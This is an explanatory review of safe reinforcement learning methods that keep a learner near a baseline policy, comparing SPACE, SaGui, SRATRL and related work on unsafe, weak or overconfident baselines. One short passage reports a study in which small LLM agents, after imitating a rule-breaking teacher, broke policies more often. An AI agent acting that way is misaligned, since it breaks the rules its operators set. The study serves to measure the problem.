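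The experiments probably didn't use the printed rule, which would have made the "fading" and fixed competitors identical. In car racing, the fixed versions moved steadily closer to the baseline, while the fading versions stayed farther from it than SPACE throughout training. Without knowing which schedule the code used, we can't tell whether SPACE beat a well-designed fading pull toward the baseline or a badly designed one.

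The printed formula for the penalty adds the gradient of the divergence to the gradient of the reward and maximises the sum, which would drive the learner away from the baseline if the weight is positive. This is probably a misprint and not an error in the experiments, because the fixed versions moved toward the baseline in car racing.

### Forty per cent more reward and ten times fewer violations

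SPACE earned 40% more reward on average than the competing methods, with a tenth as many violations, but the detailed results are less uniform.

The main comparison covers the traffic grid, the bottleneck and car racing. SPACE was the only algorithm that satisfied the cost limit on all three, and it got within the limit at least twice as fast as the others. On the bottleneck and in car racing, it earned at least 10% more reward than the best competitor. On the grid, its final reward was lower, but the competitors never found a policy within the limit.

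The appendix results for the point and ant robots weaken the headline result more. On those tasks, which make up four of the seven combinations of task and robot, Yang, Rosca and colleagues found that the fading competitors had comparable or slightly better reward and cost than SPACE. The main comparison covers only the other three combinations because they are harder. That is a reasonable choice, but it excludes the tasks on which a simpler method was just as good. In car racing, fading CPO failed to improve reward, while fading PCPO did better. SPACE's advantage over a fading penalty therefore seems greatest on difficult tasks, and part of it may come from PCPO's projection onto the cost limit.

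An average ratio can also mask large differences between tasks. If SPACE had three times fewer violations on four tasks and 38 times fewer on a fifth, the average would be ten. The only specific figure for violations at equal reward is a factor of three, from car racing.

Some of SPACE's advantage may come from tuning. Yang, Rosca and colleagues tried both of its distance measures for the projections and reported whichever worked better on each task. On point gather, this choice alone changed SPACE's final reward by 25%.

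The comparison with PCPO also leaves out the experience used to obtain the baseline. On the bottleneck task, the baseline was a trained PCPO agent. SPACE then outperformed PCPO, which supports the idea of running SPACE repeatedly. But a SPACE run takes 300 updates of 25,000 steps, or 7.5 million steps. If training the baseline took as long, the whole procedure used twice as much experience as PCPO alone. SPACE saves experience only if the baseline already exists or will be used for several tasks.

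Five runs per setting is a small number, but the computing time explains it. One SPACE update in car racing took about 970 seconds, so a full run of 600 updates took almost a week. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how the uncertainty in their results changed with the number of runs on *CRAX*, a much faster set of simulated safety tasks. It fell quickly up to five runs and slowly after that, and they chose to use ten. Five runs should be enough to detect SPACE's large effects, such as the factor of 2.3 on ant circle, but the 10% differences are less certain.

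### Later tests with unsafe baselines

No other team seems to have published a rerun of SPACE, but later experiments with other algorithms can show whether the broader pattern holds. Their results for unsafe baselines are mixed.

Tomilin and colleagues tested an extreme unsafe baseline at the highest difficulty level of four tasks. They used half the training budget to train a policy that maximised reward and ignored cost, then used that policy as the starting point for safe reinforcement learning in the other half. The comparison is fairer than SPACE's because the total budget includes the baseline's training.

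The reckless start helped only on a task in which a two-legged robot walks along a path. Agents trained safely from the beginning were too cautious on this task, while those given the reckless start learned policies that used more of the permitted cost. The reckless start did not help on a navigation task or on a task that limits how high a humanoid may rise. On a reaching task with a robot arm, all but one of the algorithms still exceeded the cost limit at the end of training.

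The success on the walking task may be weak evidence about truly dangerous baselines. At the task's lowest difficulty level, even an agent that ignored cost ended within the limit, so reward and safety may not conflict much there. The failure on the reaching task doesn't contradict SPACE's results, because the learner there only started from the reckless policy, whereas SPACE keeps the learner near its baseline.

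Another way to use an unsafe baseline is to sort its behaviour. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, trained a starting policy with a cost limit of 28, then used it to teach a learner with a limit of 18. They chose the looser limit to get more high-reward episodes and more unsafe ones.

The SIM algorithm labels an episode good if its cost is within the limit and its return is high enough. It labels an episode bad if it exceeds the cost limit or has a low return. Training moves the policy toward the good episodes and away from the bad ones. As the learner improves, SIM adds the learner's own new episodes to the good and bad sets.

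Suppose six of a baseline's ten episodes have a cost of 10 and the other four have a cost of 40. The average cost is 22, above the limit of 18, but a learner that reproduced only the six lower-cost episodes would average 10. Hoang and colleagues prove more generally that if some policy can reproduce the baseline's acceptable episodes in their original proportions and avoid all the others, that policy is safe even when the baseline is not.

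On six simulated navigation tasks, SIM earned the highest reward of the algorithms that stayed within the limit. Versions of SIM that learned only from good episodes or only from bad ones did worse on the two tasks where Hoang and colleagues tested them, so the unsafe episodes were useful as examples of what to avoid. Ordinary cloning earned more reward but broke the limit.

Hoang and colleagues also varied how long the starting policy had trained. Starting policies trained for 10 or 20 million steps led to lower final reward than one trained for 30 million. SIM with the weaker starts still outperformed PPO with a cost multiplier, which had been the second-best method, so even a poor baseline was better than none. In SPACE's two ant tasks, baseline quality had no such lasting effect, perhaps because SIM keeps learning from the baseline's good episodes, while SPACE's growing distance limit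 eventually lets the learner move away from its baseline.

SIM needs some safe episodes to copy. A baseline that violates the limit in every episode gives the learner only bad examples, and Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when safe episodes are too hard to generate.

An unsafe baseline is a more serious problem if the learner must have a safety guarantee. *SPoRt* (2025) calculates how far a policy can depart from a baseline while keeping the probability of a violation below a chosen maximum. If no action becomes more than α times as likely as it was under the baseline, then no sequence of T actions becomes more than α^T times as likely. The new policy's violation probability is therefore at most

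ε_base α^T

where ε_base is the baseline's own violation probability.

With 100-step episodes and a maximum violation probability of 10%, α can be at most 1.023 if the baseline violates safety in 1% of episodes, so each action can become at most 2.3% more likely. If the baseline does so in 5% of episodes, the limit is only 0.7%, and at 10% no change is possible. SPACE lets the learner move further from the baseline when the learner becomes less safe, but *SPoRt*'s guarantee requires it to stay closer to a more dangerous baseline, because *SPoRt* has to allow for the worst case, in which all the added probability goes to unsafe sequences. A learner that measures cost as it trains can find out which departures from the baseline make it safer, but it may commit violations in the process.

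Copying an unsafe baseline with no signal for safety is worse than either approach. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026), small language models learned only by imitating the actions of a larger one, with no reward or cost limit to counteract any unsafe behavior they copied. The safety score of one student, Qwen3.5-4B, fell from 73.3% to 36.5% after it copied a teacher that tended to break the rules. Students that copied a safe teacher committed no violations.

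### Later tests with weak baselines

The evidence on slow or unskilled baselines is more consistent. They can speed up learning without limiting the learner's final performance, as long as the learner can deviate from them.

In *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023) saved driving policies at different stages of training to get teachers of high, medium and low skill. They compared two kinds of rule for when a teacher should take over from a student in a driving simulator.

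Under one rule, the teacher takes over when the student's action differs too much from its own. A cautious teacher that stays behind slow cars will then block every attempt to overtake them. Xue and colleagues prove that, under this rule, the return during training can exceed the teacher's return by only a limited amount. In the experiments, an algorithm with a similar rule did much worse with the medium- and low-performing teachers.

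The paper's own algorithm, TS2C, compares estimated returns instead. The teacher takes over if the estimated return of its action exceeds that of the student's by more than a set margin, or if the estimates are too uncertain. The student can therefore overtake when that looks worthwhile. TS2C converged within 200,000 steps whichever teacher it used, and its students earned higher returns than the imperfect teachers on road layouts not seen during training.

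TS2C also crashed and left the road less often during training than the other methods in which a teacher takes over. But its safety guarantee is relative to the teacher, because the bound on training cost is the teacher's own cost plus terms for the permitted margin and for any extra reward. With the racing driver as teacher, the bound would permit driving as dangerous as the racing driver's.

A student can eventually become safer than its cautious teacher. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, the driving teacher came from a different traffic task. In medium-density traffic, it had much lower cost and fewer crashes than an untrained student, so it was useful at first. The final student drove faster, earned more reward and had a lower cost than the teacher, whose habits were generally safe but didn't quite suit the new traffic.

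The variety of a baseline's behaviour matters as well as its skill. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) compared demonstrations from a simple controller with the same number of more varied demonstrations. The simple controller gave the agent a quick start with a mediocre policy. With the varied demonstrations, the agent took longer to learn to reach the goal, but the wider range of skills made it easier to distinguish successful behaviour from unsafe behaviour.

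A teacher's guidance may be worth learning from even when its final answer is wrong. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) trained a language model on a teacher's guidance for mathematics problems, including problems the teacher had got wrong. The model averaged 55.0% on three sets of competition problems when the guidance on those wrongly answered problems had full weight, 55.5% when it was ignored, and 56.4% when its weight was reduced. The differences are small, and on one of the three sets ignoring that guidance was slightly better than reducing its weight.

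Removing imitation altogether is also risky. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026) found that performance collapsed without an explicit imitation term, even though a reliable rule-based teacher still chose some of the actions during training. In theory, the situations a baseline visits can be enough to teach the learner, but a neural network may not learn enough from limited experience of them.

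## Whether rising cost should tighten or loosen the pull

An engineer who pulls a learner toward a baseline has to decide how strong the pull should be at each stage of training. The simplest rule keeps the pull weight β constant, but a pull strong enough to help early in training can hold the learner back later. Another common rule fades the pull on a fixed schedule, for example by multiplying β by 0.99 after every update, whether or not the learner has become safe. A responsive rule instead adjusts β according to the learner's measured cost.

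When cost rises, SPACE loosens the pull toward the baseline by raising its distance limit, while a method called SaGui (short for "safe guide") tightens it. SPACE allows for an unsafe baseline, so rising cost may mean that the learner is too close to it. Yang, Simão and colleagues, who developed SaGui, assume a safe baseline, so rising cost suggests that the learner has moved too far from it.

SaGui's rule would pull an unsafe learner toward even more dangerous behavior if the baseline were reckless. SPACE's rule would loosen the pull toward a safe baseline when the learner most needs its guidance, although the separate projection onto the cost limit would still correct the learner.

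### How SaGui trains and uses its guide

SaGui's baseline is a guide that trains in a controlled environment, with a cost signal but no task reward. A guide trained only to avoid costs could do so by standing still. To make it explore, Yang, Simão and colleagues reward it for the distance it moves at each step and for varying its actions.

The guide then enters the real task, where violations matter. A theorem guarantees that it stays within the cost limit there if

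- both tasks have the same actions;
- the cost limit in the controlled environment is no higher than the real one;
- anything the guide can't observe makes no difference to the expected cost of an action, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards.

In the experiments, the guide can detect hazards but not the goal. The last condition, as written, therefore fails for a policy that drives to the goal, because that policy's cost depends on whether a hazard is in the way. But the proof needs the condition only for policies that ignore the goal, as the guide does.

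A separate policy, the student, learns the real task. On top of the task reward, it receives

β ln( π_B(a) / π(a) )

at each step, where π_B is the guide. Averaged over the student's actions, this is the familiar penalty −β KL(π ‖ π_B). SaGui sets β equal to the cost multiplier, λ, so the pull strengthens while the student is over the cost limit and weakens once it is within it. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, had already used this rule in an earlier version of the method.

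The pull can't protect a student that has just started to learn from it, so SaGui also lets the guide take control. The student starts each episode, and after the first step that incurs a cost, the guide acts until the episode ends.

Suppose an episode has ten bends and a new student, driving alone, overtakes blind on 5 of them on average. That average falls to 1.4 if a guide that overtakes blind 5% of the time takes over after the student's first blind overtake, but rises to 6.6 if the reckless baseline takes over instead.

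The switch can't prevent the first unsafe step, so it suits tasks where a few such steps are tolerable. The limits in the experiments were 5, 8 and 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps.

The student also learns from the steps the guide controls. These contain many actions the student would not have chosen, which can make its value estimates unstable, so SaGui draws only 25% of its training samples from them. It also weights each of these samples by how likely the student is to take that action, relative to the guide, and keeps the weight between 0.1 and 2.

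### Ten runs of each variant

Yang, Simão and colleagues tested SaGui on three navigation tasks in Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated safety tasks. The easiest has one hazard in a fixed place. The next has a car-like robot, four hazards, four vases and a goal that moves between episodes. The hardest has eight hazards, a vase and a goal, all of which move. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds.

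On the easiest task, they changed one part of SaGui at a time:

| Variant | Safety during training | What the student learned |
|---|---|---|
| Full SaGui | Within the limit | A safe policy with high return |
| Constant pull weight | Within the limit | Slower to reach a high return |
| Pull weight that fades on a timetable | Within the limit | Slower to reach a high return |
| Guide without the movement reward | Within the limit | Slower to reach a high return |
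| Guide collects all the data | Within the limit | No safe, optimal policy |
| Student collects all the data | Over the limit early on | A safe policy, similar to full SaGui's |

The switch kept training safe regardless of the pull weight, and the responsive weight made learning faster. This is direct evidence for tying β to λ, but it comes from the easiest task, and the results for constant and fading pulls depend on the weight and schedule chosen.

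The harder tasks provide stronger evidence for handing control to the guide after a cost. One version of SaGui instead reduced the guide's share of control on a schedule. Training with that version was unsafe on both harder tasks, whereas full SaGui stayed within the limit on all three tasks.

EGPO (Expert Guided Policy Optimization) was the only other method that stayed safe throughout training, and it had an advantage because its expert had trained on the target task. Its student still did not become safe on its own, which Yang, Simão and colleagues attribute to the lack of a pull toward the expert. Starting from a pretrained policy did not obviously improve results, except for CPO on the easiest task.

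As with SPACE, these comparisons don't count the experience used to train the baseline.

### Why tightening needs a safe guide

In the tractor example, the policy with the best penalised score is proportional to π_B(a) exp((r(a) − λc(a))/β). Setting β = λ turns this into

π(a) ∝ π_B(a) exp( r(a)/λ − c(a) )

The multiplier has dropped out of the cost term, so raising λ makes reward matter less but no longer makes cost matter more. However large λ becomes, the learner's odds of overtaking blind can't fall below the baseline's odds divided by e (about 2.7). The reckless baseline's odds are 7 to 3, so the learner's probability of overtaking blind stays above 46%.

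The table shows the probability of overtaking blind with the reckless baseline and with a guide that overtakes blind only 5% of the time. The guide splits its other decisions between waiting and following in the same ratio as the baseline.

| Cost multiplier λ | Reckless baseline, β = λ | 5% guide, β = λ | Reckless baseline, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 30% | 79% |
| 1 | 60% | 3.3% | 60% |
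| 10 | 48% | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| No upper limit | 46% | 1.9% | 0% |

With the reckless baseline and β = λ, the learner never gets near the limit of 10%, so λ keeps rising. The learner ends up ignoring reward but still overtakes blind almost half the time. With β fixed at 1, a λ of 3.6 is enough to bring the learner within the limit.

With the 5% guide, a large λ brings the learner to about 2%, which is safer than the guide. The guide doesn't have to satisfy the limit, because by the same formula, a large enough λ brings the learner within it for any guide that overtakes blind less than about 23% of the time.

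This idealised calculation covers a single decision and assumes that the rewards and costs are known and that the learner always finds the best policy. It also describes a use that Yang, Simão and colleagues never claimed to cover, since their method starts from a safe guide.

The result also depends on the units of cost. Suppose each blind overtake counted as 4 units instead of 1 and the limit rose from 0.1 to 0.4. The safety requirement would be the same, but a large λ could now bring the learner with the reckless baseline down to 4%. Setting β = λ equates one unit of cost with one nat of distance from the guide, and there is no general reason to do so. A designer could set β to a fraction of λ instead, but the right fraction depends on how unsafe the guide is.

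The algorithm also departs from the formula, which holds when the bonus for randomness has weight λ. The algorithm adds λ ln π_B(a) to the reward and adjusts the weight of that bonus separately. If the weight is half of λ, the lowest possible probability of overtaking blind rises from 46% to 57%.

A safe guide can still hold the student back. The pull is meant to disappear once the student is safe, but λ falls to zero only if the student would respect the limit without a penalty. In the tractor example it would not, because overtaking blind earns the most reward. With the 5% guide, λ and β both settle at about 0.25, and the student earns 0.74 instead of the best safe policy's 0.82.

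### Loosening the pull relative to cost

SaGui keeps β/λ at 1, so as λ rises, the pull tightens relative to reward but not relative to cost. If β is constant, β/λ falls as λ rises, so even a constant pull loosens relative to cost when the learner is unsafe.

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) loosens the pull in a similar way for a learner that has only recordings and can't practise. The main set of recordings has high return and varying degrees of safety, and a small separate set shows unsafe behaviour. OSIL learns from both sets to estimate the cost of each action, then trains a policy to imitate the main set while avoiding costly actions.

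The weight on imitation stays at 1, and the weight on cost is

w = w₀ / average of exp( Q_C(recorded action) − Q_C(policy's action) )

where Q_C is the estimated future cost and w₀ is a constant. If the policy's actions cost 1 unit more than the recorded ones in every state, the weight is 2.7w₀. If they cost 1 unit less, it is 0.37w₀.

Across six simulated tasks, OSIL outperformed the best competing method on safety by a factor of nearly 2.8, with competitive reward. Burnwal and colleagues varied the number of unsafe recordings on only one task, where performance gradually declined as they reduced the number from 50 to 5.

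The weighting rule compares the policy with the recordings, not with the cost limit. If nearly all the recordings are dangerous, an equally dangerous policy still gets only the ordinary weight, w₀.

### A cautious teacher for changing lanes

SRATRL, the method in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (June 2026), applies SaGui's tightening rule to lane changes on a simulated highway. The teacher learned on a simpler road, with a reward for moving but none for the eventual task. The cost measures how closely the car drives to others. It is zero if the gap is at least the distance the car travels in 1.2 seconds, and it approaches 1 as the gap closes. At 20 metres per second, for example, a 12-metre gap gives a cost of 0.5.

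SRATRL uses the teacher in three ways:

- **Takeover.** If the cost of a step exceeds a threshold, the teacher drives for the rest of the episode. After each 4,000 steps, the threshold changes by 0.5 × (0.05 − the teacher's recent share of the driving).
- **Pull.** Each action earns an extra λ ln π_B(a). An action that the teacher takes half the time loses 0.69λ, and one that it takes 1% of the time loses 4.6λ.
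- **Weighting of data.** The teacher's steps count for less if the student would be unlikely to act the same way. If the teacher takes an action with probability 0.8 and the student with probability 0.2, the step gets a weight of 0.25, unless that falls outside preset bounds.

The takeover rule is self-reinforcing. If the teacher drives more than 5% of the time, the threshold falls and the teacher takes over more readily. If it drives less, the threshold rises and the student gets more freedom. Like the pull, the rule works only if the teacher is safer than the student.

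After 500,000 training steps, SRATRL drove 6.9% faster than PPO with a cost multiplier and had 75% fewer crashes, averaged over light, medium and heavy traffic. SRATRL crashed in about 1.3% of episodes, compared with about 5.3% for PPO. PPO had no teacher, so SRATRL's advantage over it reflects both having a teacher and how SRATRL uses one. EGPO, which also had a teacher, crashed in about 2.7% of episodes and drove about 4% slower than SRATRL.

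In a test with recorded traffic from US Highway 101, SRATRL crashed in 9% of episodes and PPO in 15%. The recorded cars can't brake for the learner, which may explain part of the increase.

The ablations show how much each part contributed in medium traffic:

| Version | Reward | Cost | Episodes with a crash | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SRATRL | 47.34 | 0.11 | 1% | 21.80 |
| Fixed takeover rule | 46.99 | 0.28 | 6% | 19.27 |
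| No pull | 47.23 | 0.19 | 2% | 21.44 |
| No weighting of data | 47.04 | 0.14 | 5% | 20.07 |
| Fixed takeover rule, no pull | 41.76 | 0.44 | 21% | 19.37 |
| Fixed takeover rule, no pull or weighting | 37.30 | 0.75 | 39% | 20.09 |

Removing only the pull had a small effect. But with a fixed takeover rule, removing the pull raised the crash rate from 6% to 21%, so the adaptive takeover seems to compensate for a missing pull.

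Surprisingly, SAC-Lagrangian (last row), a standard algorithm with a cost multiplier and no teacher, crashed in only 8% of episodes. Using a cautious teacher crudely led to nearly five times as many crashes, although the car kept safer distances on average.

None of these ablations replaces the responsive pull with a constant or fading one, so they show that a pull helps, but not that its weight should follow λ.

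SRATRL has no formal safety guarantee either. A theorem bounds how far the return of the combined teacher and student can differ from the teacher's, but the bound is very loose at the study's discount factor of 0.99. If the student gives every action a probability of at least 1%, the bound is informative only when the teacher is in control almost everywhere the two disagree.

### Fading the pull toward a rule-based driver

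*Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (September 2025) gradually weakens the pull toward a slow but safe baseline. In its simulated task, two slow vehicles trap the learner's car. The car can escape by slowing down, moving into a gap behind one of them and then overtaking. Ordinary reinforcement learning rarely finds this manoeuvre because slowing down reduces reward at first.

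A simple rule-based controller escapes every time but drives conservatively. To add randomness, the study gives the controller's chosen action a probability of 90% and each of the other eight actions 1.25%.

The pull weight starts at 2 and stays at 200 times the weight on randomness, which the algorithm adjusts during training. The target for randomness, measured as entropy, is −1, but the entropy of a choice among nine actions can't be negative. Under the standard update, the weight on randomness therefore only falls, and the pull weakens with it, even if the learner starts to drive dangerously.

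The pull is very strong at first. With a weight of 2, another action becomes as likely as the controller's choice only if it is worth about 2 ln(0.9/0.0125) ≈ 8.6 more. Perfect driving has a discounted return of just under 5, so only avoiding the 10-point penalty for an accident could give an action that large an advantage. Once the weight has fallen to 0.2, an advantage of 0.86 is enough.

The learner also trains on 200 recorded episodes of the controller's driving. Their share of the training data falls from 60% to zero over the first 1,000 episodes. Each recorded action earns a bonus of 2, about twice the largest ordinary reward for a step, so the recordings act as another fading pull toward the controller.

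| Driver | Escaped the trap | Total reward | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based controller | 100% | 24.70 | 0% |
| Learner without help | 0% | 21.32 | 0% |
| Learner with the KL pull only | 0% | 26.77 | 0% |
| Learner with the recordings only | 100% | 36.68 | 5% |
| Learner with both | 100% | 44.92 | 0% |

With both kinds of help, the learner earned 82% more reward than the controller. But with the KL pull alone, the learner never escaped, even though the controller it imitated always did. The paper suggests that the pull limited exploration.

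The pull may also have faded before the learner mastered the manoeuvre. The discount factor is 0.8 and the car acts twice a second, so a reward five seconds away has only 11% of its full weight. Once the pull has gone, the learner has little incentive to slow down now to drive faster later. A run with a constant pull would help distinguish these explanations.

Both kinds of help together also produced no collisions, but the 5% collision rate for the recordings alone is weak evidence of a difference. Another method in the study had a collision rate of 5% with a standard deviation of 22.36%, which exactly matches one collision in 20 runs. If all the tests were that small, a single collision could account for the difference.

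The task penalizes accidents but sets no cost limit, and the baseline never crashed. The results therefore support fading the pull toward a safe, slow baseline, but the experiments didn't include an unsafe one.

### What to measure about the baseline

Before choosing a rule, a designer needs to know the baseline's cost in the new task. If it is lower than the learner's, a stronger pull should usually make the learner safer, and if it is higher, a weaker pull should. The designer also needs to compare the baseline's cost with the limit, because a learner can lower its cost by moving toward the baseline and still exceed it.

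How long the pull should last depends partly on the baseline's return. A safe but slow baseline helps most early on, so its pull should fade once the learner can stay within the limit without it. Fading the pull on a timetable requires less knowledge of the baseline, since the pull eventually ends whatever the baseline is like, but the designer has to guess when the learner will be ready.

None of these methods estimates the baseline's cost during training and uses it to decide whether to tighten or loosen the pull. SPACE adjusts the pull using only the learner's own cost and return. Yang, Rosca and colleagues note that the learner has to stay close to the baseline to find out how good and how safe it is, but SPACE keeps no separate estimate of either.

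The SRATRL study measured its teacher's cost in the target task, but the algorithm doesn't use the result. The teacher's average cost was 0.25, compared with 1.96 for an untrained student and 0.11 for the final one. Tightening the pull toward the teacher therefore made sense at the start, but by the end it could have made the student less safe.

The TS2C algorithm of Xue and colleagues comes closest to measuring the baseline as part of training. Its teacher first drives alone to collect data for the value estimates that later determine when it takes over, but these estimates are of return, not cost.

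SaGui and SRATRL could estimate the baseline's cost from data they already collect, because the baseline controls part of many episodes. But the baseline takes over after something has gone wrong, so the estimate may be higher than its cost in ordinary conditions.

The closer the baseline is to the limit, the more data is needed to tell whether it meets the limit. In the tractor example, a dozen decisions would be enough to identify the reckless driver, who would overtake blind in about eight of them. If a baseline overtakes blind 9% of the time, confirming that it meets a 10% limit would take roughly 3,000 decisions.

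## When the baseline is confident about situations it never saw

Even a skilled and careful demonstrator can produce a harmful baseline, because the demonstrations cover only the situations the demonstrator reached, and a learner soon gets into others. A neural network cloned from the demonstrations still picks an action in those new situations, and it can do so with more confidence than in the ones it was trained on. When that happens, the learner is pulled most strongly toward the baseline in situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

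### What false certainty costs the learner

Many robot and driving policies are Gaussian, with a mean and standard deviation that the network computes from the current state. If the learner has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the baseline has μ_B and σ_B, then

KL(π ‖ π_B) = ln(σ_B/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ_B)²) / (2σ_B²) − 1/2

The gap term, (μ − μ_B)²/(2σ_B²), penalizes a policy whose average action differs from the baseline's. This penalty affects training through the gradient of the baseline's log-probability, whose size for an action a is |a − μ_B|/σ_B². Both grow a hundredfold when the baseline's standard deviation shrinks tenfold.

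Suppose a steering value of 0 means straight ahead and 1 means full lock. The baseline steers at 0, but the best value is 0.5, and the return falls by 5(a − 0.5)² for any other value a. With a pull weight of β = 0.1, the closed form for the best penalised policy gives the learner's average steering:

| Baseline's standard deviation | Gap term at 0.5 (nats) | Gradient at 0.5 | Learner's average steering |
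|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1,250 | 5,000 | 0.005 |

The baseline outputs the same wrong action in every row. This has almost no effect on the learner when the baseline is unsure, but when the baseline is very sure, the learner barely turns the wheel.

A confident baseline also penalises randomness in the learner's actions. If the two policies have the same mean, but the learner's standard deviation is 0.1 and the baseline's is 0.01, the penalty is 47 nats. The learner can avoid this only by acting less randomly, and so exploring less.

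### How a clone becomes overconfident

Cloning usually means choosing the network weights that make the recorded actions as probable as possible. At the demonstrated states, the recorded actions constrain the predicted mean and spread. At other states there are no recorded actions, so the spread is whatever the network happens to extrapolate.

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, measured that spread for a simulated robot hand opening a door. The clone's variance (the square of its standard deviation) was fairly small along the demonstrated paths and fell to nearly zero away from them. Further training made this worse, as the variance away from those paths, averaged over five runs, kept falling.

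The usual remedies did not fix this overconfidence. A bonus for randomness raised the variance somewhat, but it was still high near the data and low elsewhere, with odd patches of high variance. A penalty on large weights didn't correct the pattern either, and a strong one made the network fit the demonstrations badly. With ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks, the variance still collapsed in some regions.

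The mean can go wrong too. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, found that ordinary cloned policies typically drift to the limits of the action range away from the data, partly because a tanh function squeezes the network's output into the range from −1 to 1. An output of 3 becomes 0.995, which is almost full lock. If the standard deviation before squeezing is 0.5, the log-density before squeezing is 3²/(2 × 0.5²) = 18 nats lower at straight ahead than at the mean. An extreme mean can therefore create a strong pull even if the variance hasn't collapsed.

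### Testing the effect on learning

To check that low variance harms learning, Rudner and colleagues took a baseline whose average actions earned 60% of the optimal return on simulated walking and running tasks, and set its variance by hand to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. For a gap of 0.5, the gap term is then 12.5, 25 or 125 nats. As the variance fell, the penalty and the gradients grew sharply, training became unstable, and returns dropped or stopped improving. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

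This experiment can't distinguish the effect of false certainty from that of too strong a pull. Cutting a constant variance tenfold multiplies the gap term by ten, just as raising β tenfold does, so a designer could have reduced β to compensate.

A second experiment, on the door task, is more convincing. The baselines differed only in their variances, and their shared average actions opened the door about 80% of the time. When the variances came from a neural network, an ensemble or a network with dropout (which estimates uncertainty by switching off random units), the learner succeeded at most 20% of the time, far less often than the baseline it was imitating, and its performance eventually deteriorated. When the variances came from a Gaussian process, the learner succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

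### A baseline that grows less certain with distance

A Gaussian process predicts an action by comparing the current state with every demonstrated state. A function called the kernel, k, measures how similar two states are. If S is the set of demonstrated states, the variance at state s is

k(s, s) − k(s, S) k(S, S)⁻¹ k(S, s)

The first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is how much the demonstrations reduce it. (Rudner and colleagues print a plus sign between them, which would make the variance largest at the demonstrations.) Far from the data, the similarities approach zero, so the second term vanishes and the uncertainty returns to its starting value.

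With a single noise-free demonstration, a starting variance of 1 and the squared-exponential kernel that Rudner and colleagues used for the locomotion tasks, the variance at a distance of d length scales from the demonstration is 1 − exp(−d²). A gap of 0.5 then carries a penalty of 12.6 nats at a tenth of a length scale, 0.20 at one length scale and 0.13 at two. The learner therefore has to follow the demonstrator closely near the demonstration but is almost free to deviate elsewhere.

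Rudner and colleagues tested this baseline on three locomotion tasks, with 15 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, and on two robot-hand tasks, with 25 demonstrations of 200 steps. On the locomotion tasks, it led to higher returns than all the competing methods. One of them, BRAC, used the same learning algorithm with a neural-network baseline, but learned more slowly and ended with lower returns. The first robot-hand task was opening a door, where the learner reached a stable 90% success rate within 100,000 steps, while AWAC, the previous best method, needed four times as many. The second was turning a pen to a target position, where the learner matched or beat the alternatives.

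The Gaussian process's advantage depended on how much data there was. On one running task, ensembles and dropout networks were competitive with it when they had all 15 demonstrations. With only one, they fell further behind the Gaussian process, which did as well as it had with 15.

### Why a floor on the variance is not enough

Setting a minimum for the baseline's variance does not always fix this problem. Rudner and colleagues used a minimum of about 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1) for all their neural-network and ensemble baselines, and the door experiment still failed.

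Even with that floor, the pull toward the baseline is strong. The hand has 28 degrees of freedom, and if the learner differs from the baseline by 0.5 in each of them, the gap terms add up to 350 nats. Raising the floor to a variance of 1 would cut this to 3.5 nats, but it would also weaken the pull at the demonstrated states, where the baseline is worth copying. A floor limits the penalty but doesn't make it larger near the demonstrated states than away from them.

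Learning failed even with the variance kept at or above 0.01, so exploding gradients are not the whole problem. That floor limits the gradient for a gap of 0.5 to at most 50 in any one dimension, which suggests that a moderate pull toward a bad action can be enough to spoil learning.

Changing the shape of the distribution didn't help much either. A Laplace distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so its gradient scales with 1/σ_B instead of 1/σ_B². A learner with a Laplace baseline did slightly better on one walking task than a learner without demonstrations, but learned nothing useful on the two hand tasks.

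### When the demonstrations contain no recovery

The baseline's false confidence is most dangerous when the learner needs an action that the demonstrator never had to take. A careful driver rarely skids, so the recordings rarely show how to recover from one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, points out that all forms of cloning share this weakness, because a policy's own small errors lead it to states that the training data don't cover.

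More data only partly solves this. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) notes that people recording recoveries have to anticipate which unfamiliar states the robot will reach. *Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2026) instead adds noisy copies of the demonstrated states, each paired with the original action. For a car, a copy placed nearer the ditch would still be paired with driving straight on.

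Suppose the car is drifting toward the ditch, the baseline steers straight ahead, and a correction of 0.5 would reduce the expected cost by 1. If we ignore reward, the correction improves the penalised objective only if the cost multiplier λ exceeds β times the gap term. At β = 0.1, λ has to exceed 1.25 if the baseline's standard deviation is 0.1, and 125 if it is 0.01. Because the multiplier applies to the whole task, a value of 125 would make the learner far too cautious everywhere else. If skids are rare, λ may not rise at all, because the average cost can stay within the limit even if the car goes into the ditch every time it skids.

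If the guide is an overconfident clone, SaGui's rule of setting β equal to λ would make this worse. Raising λ would raise both sides equally. The correction would be worthwhile only if it saved more than 12.5 units of cost in the first case or 1,250 in the second.

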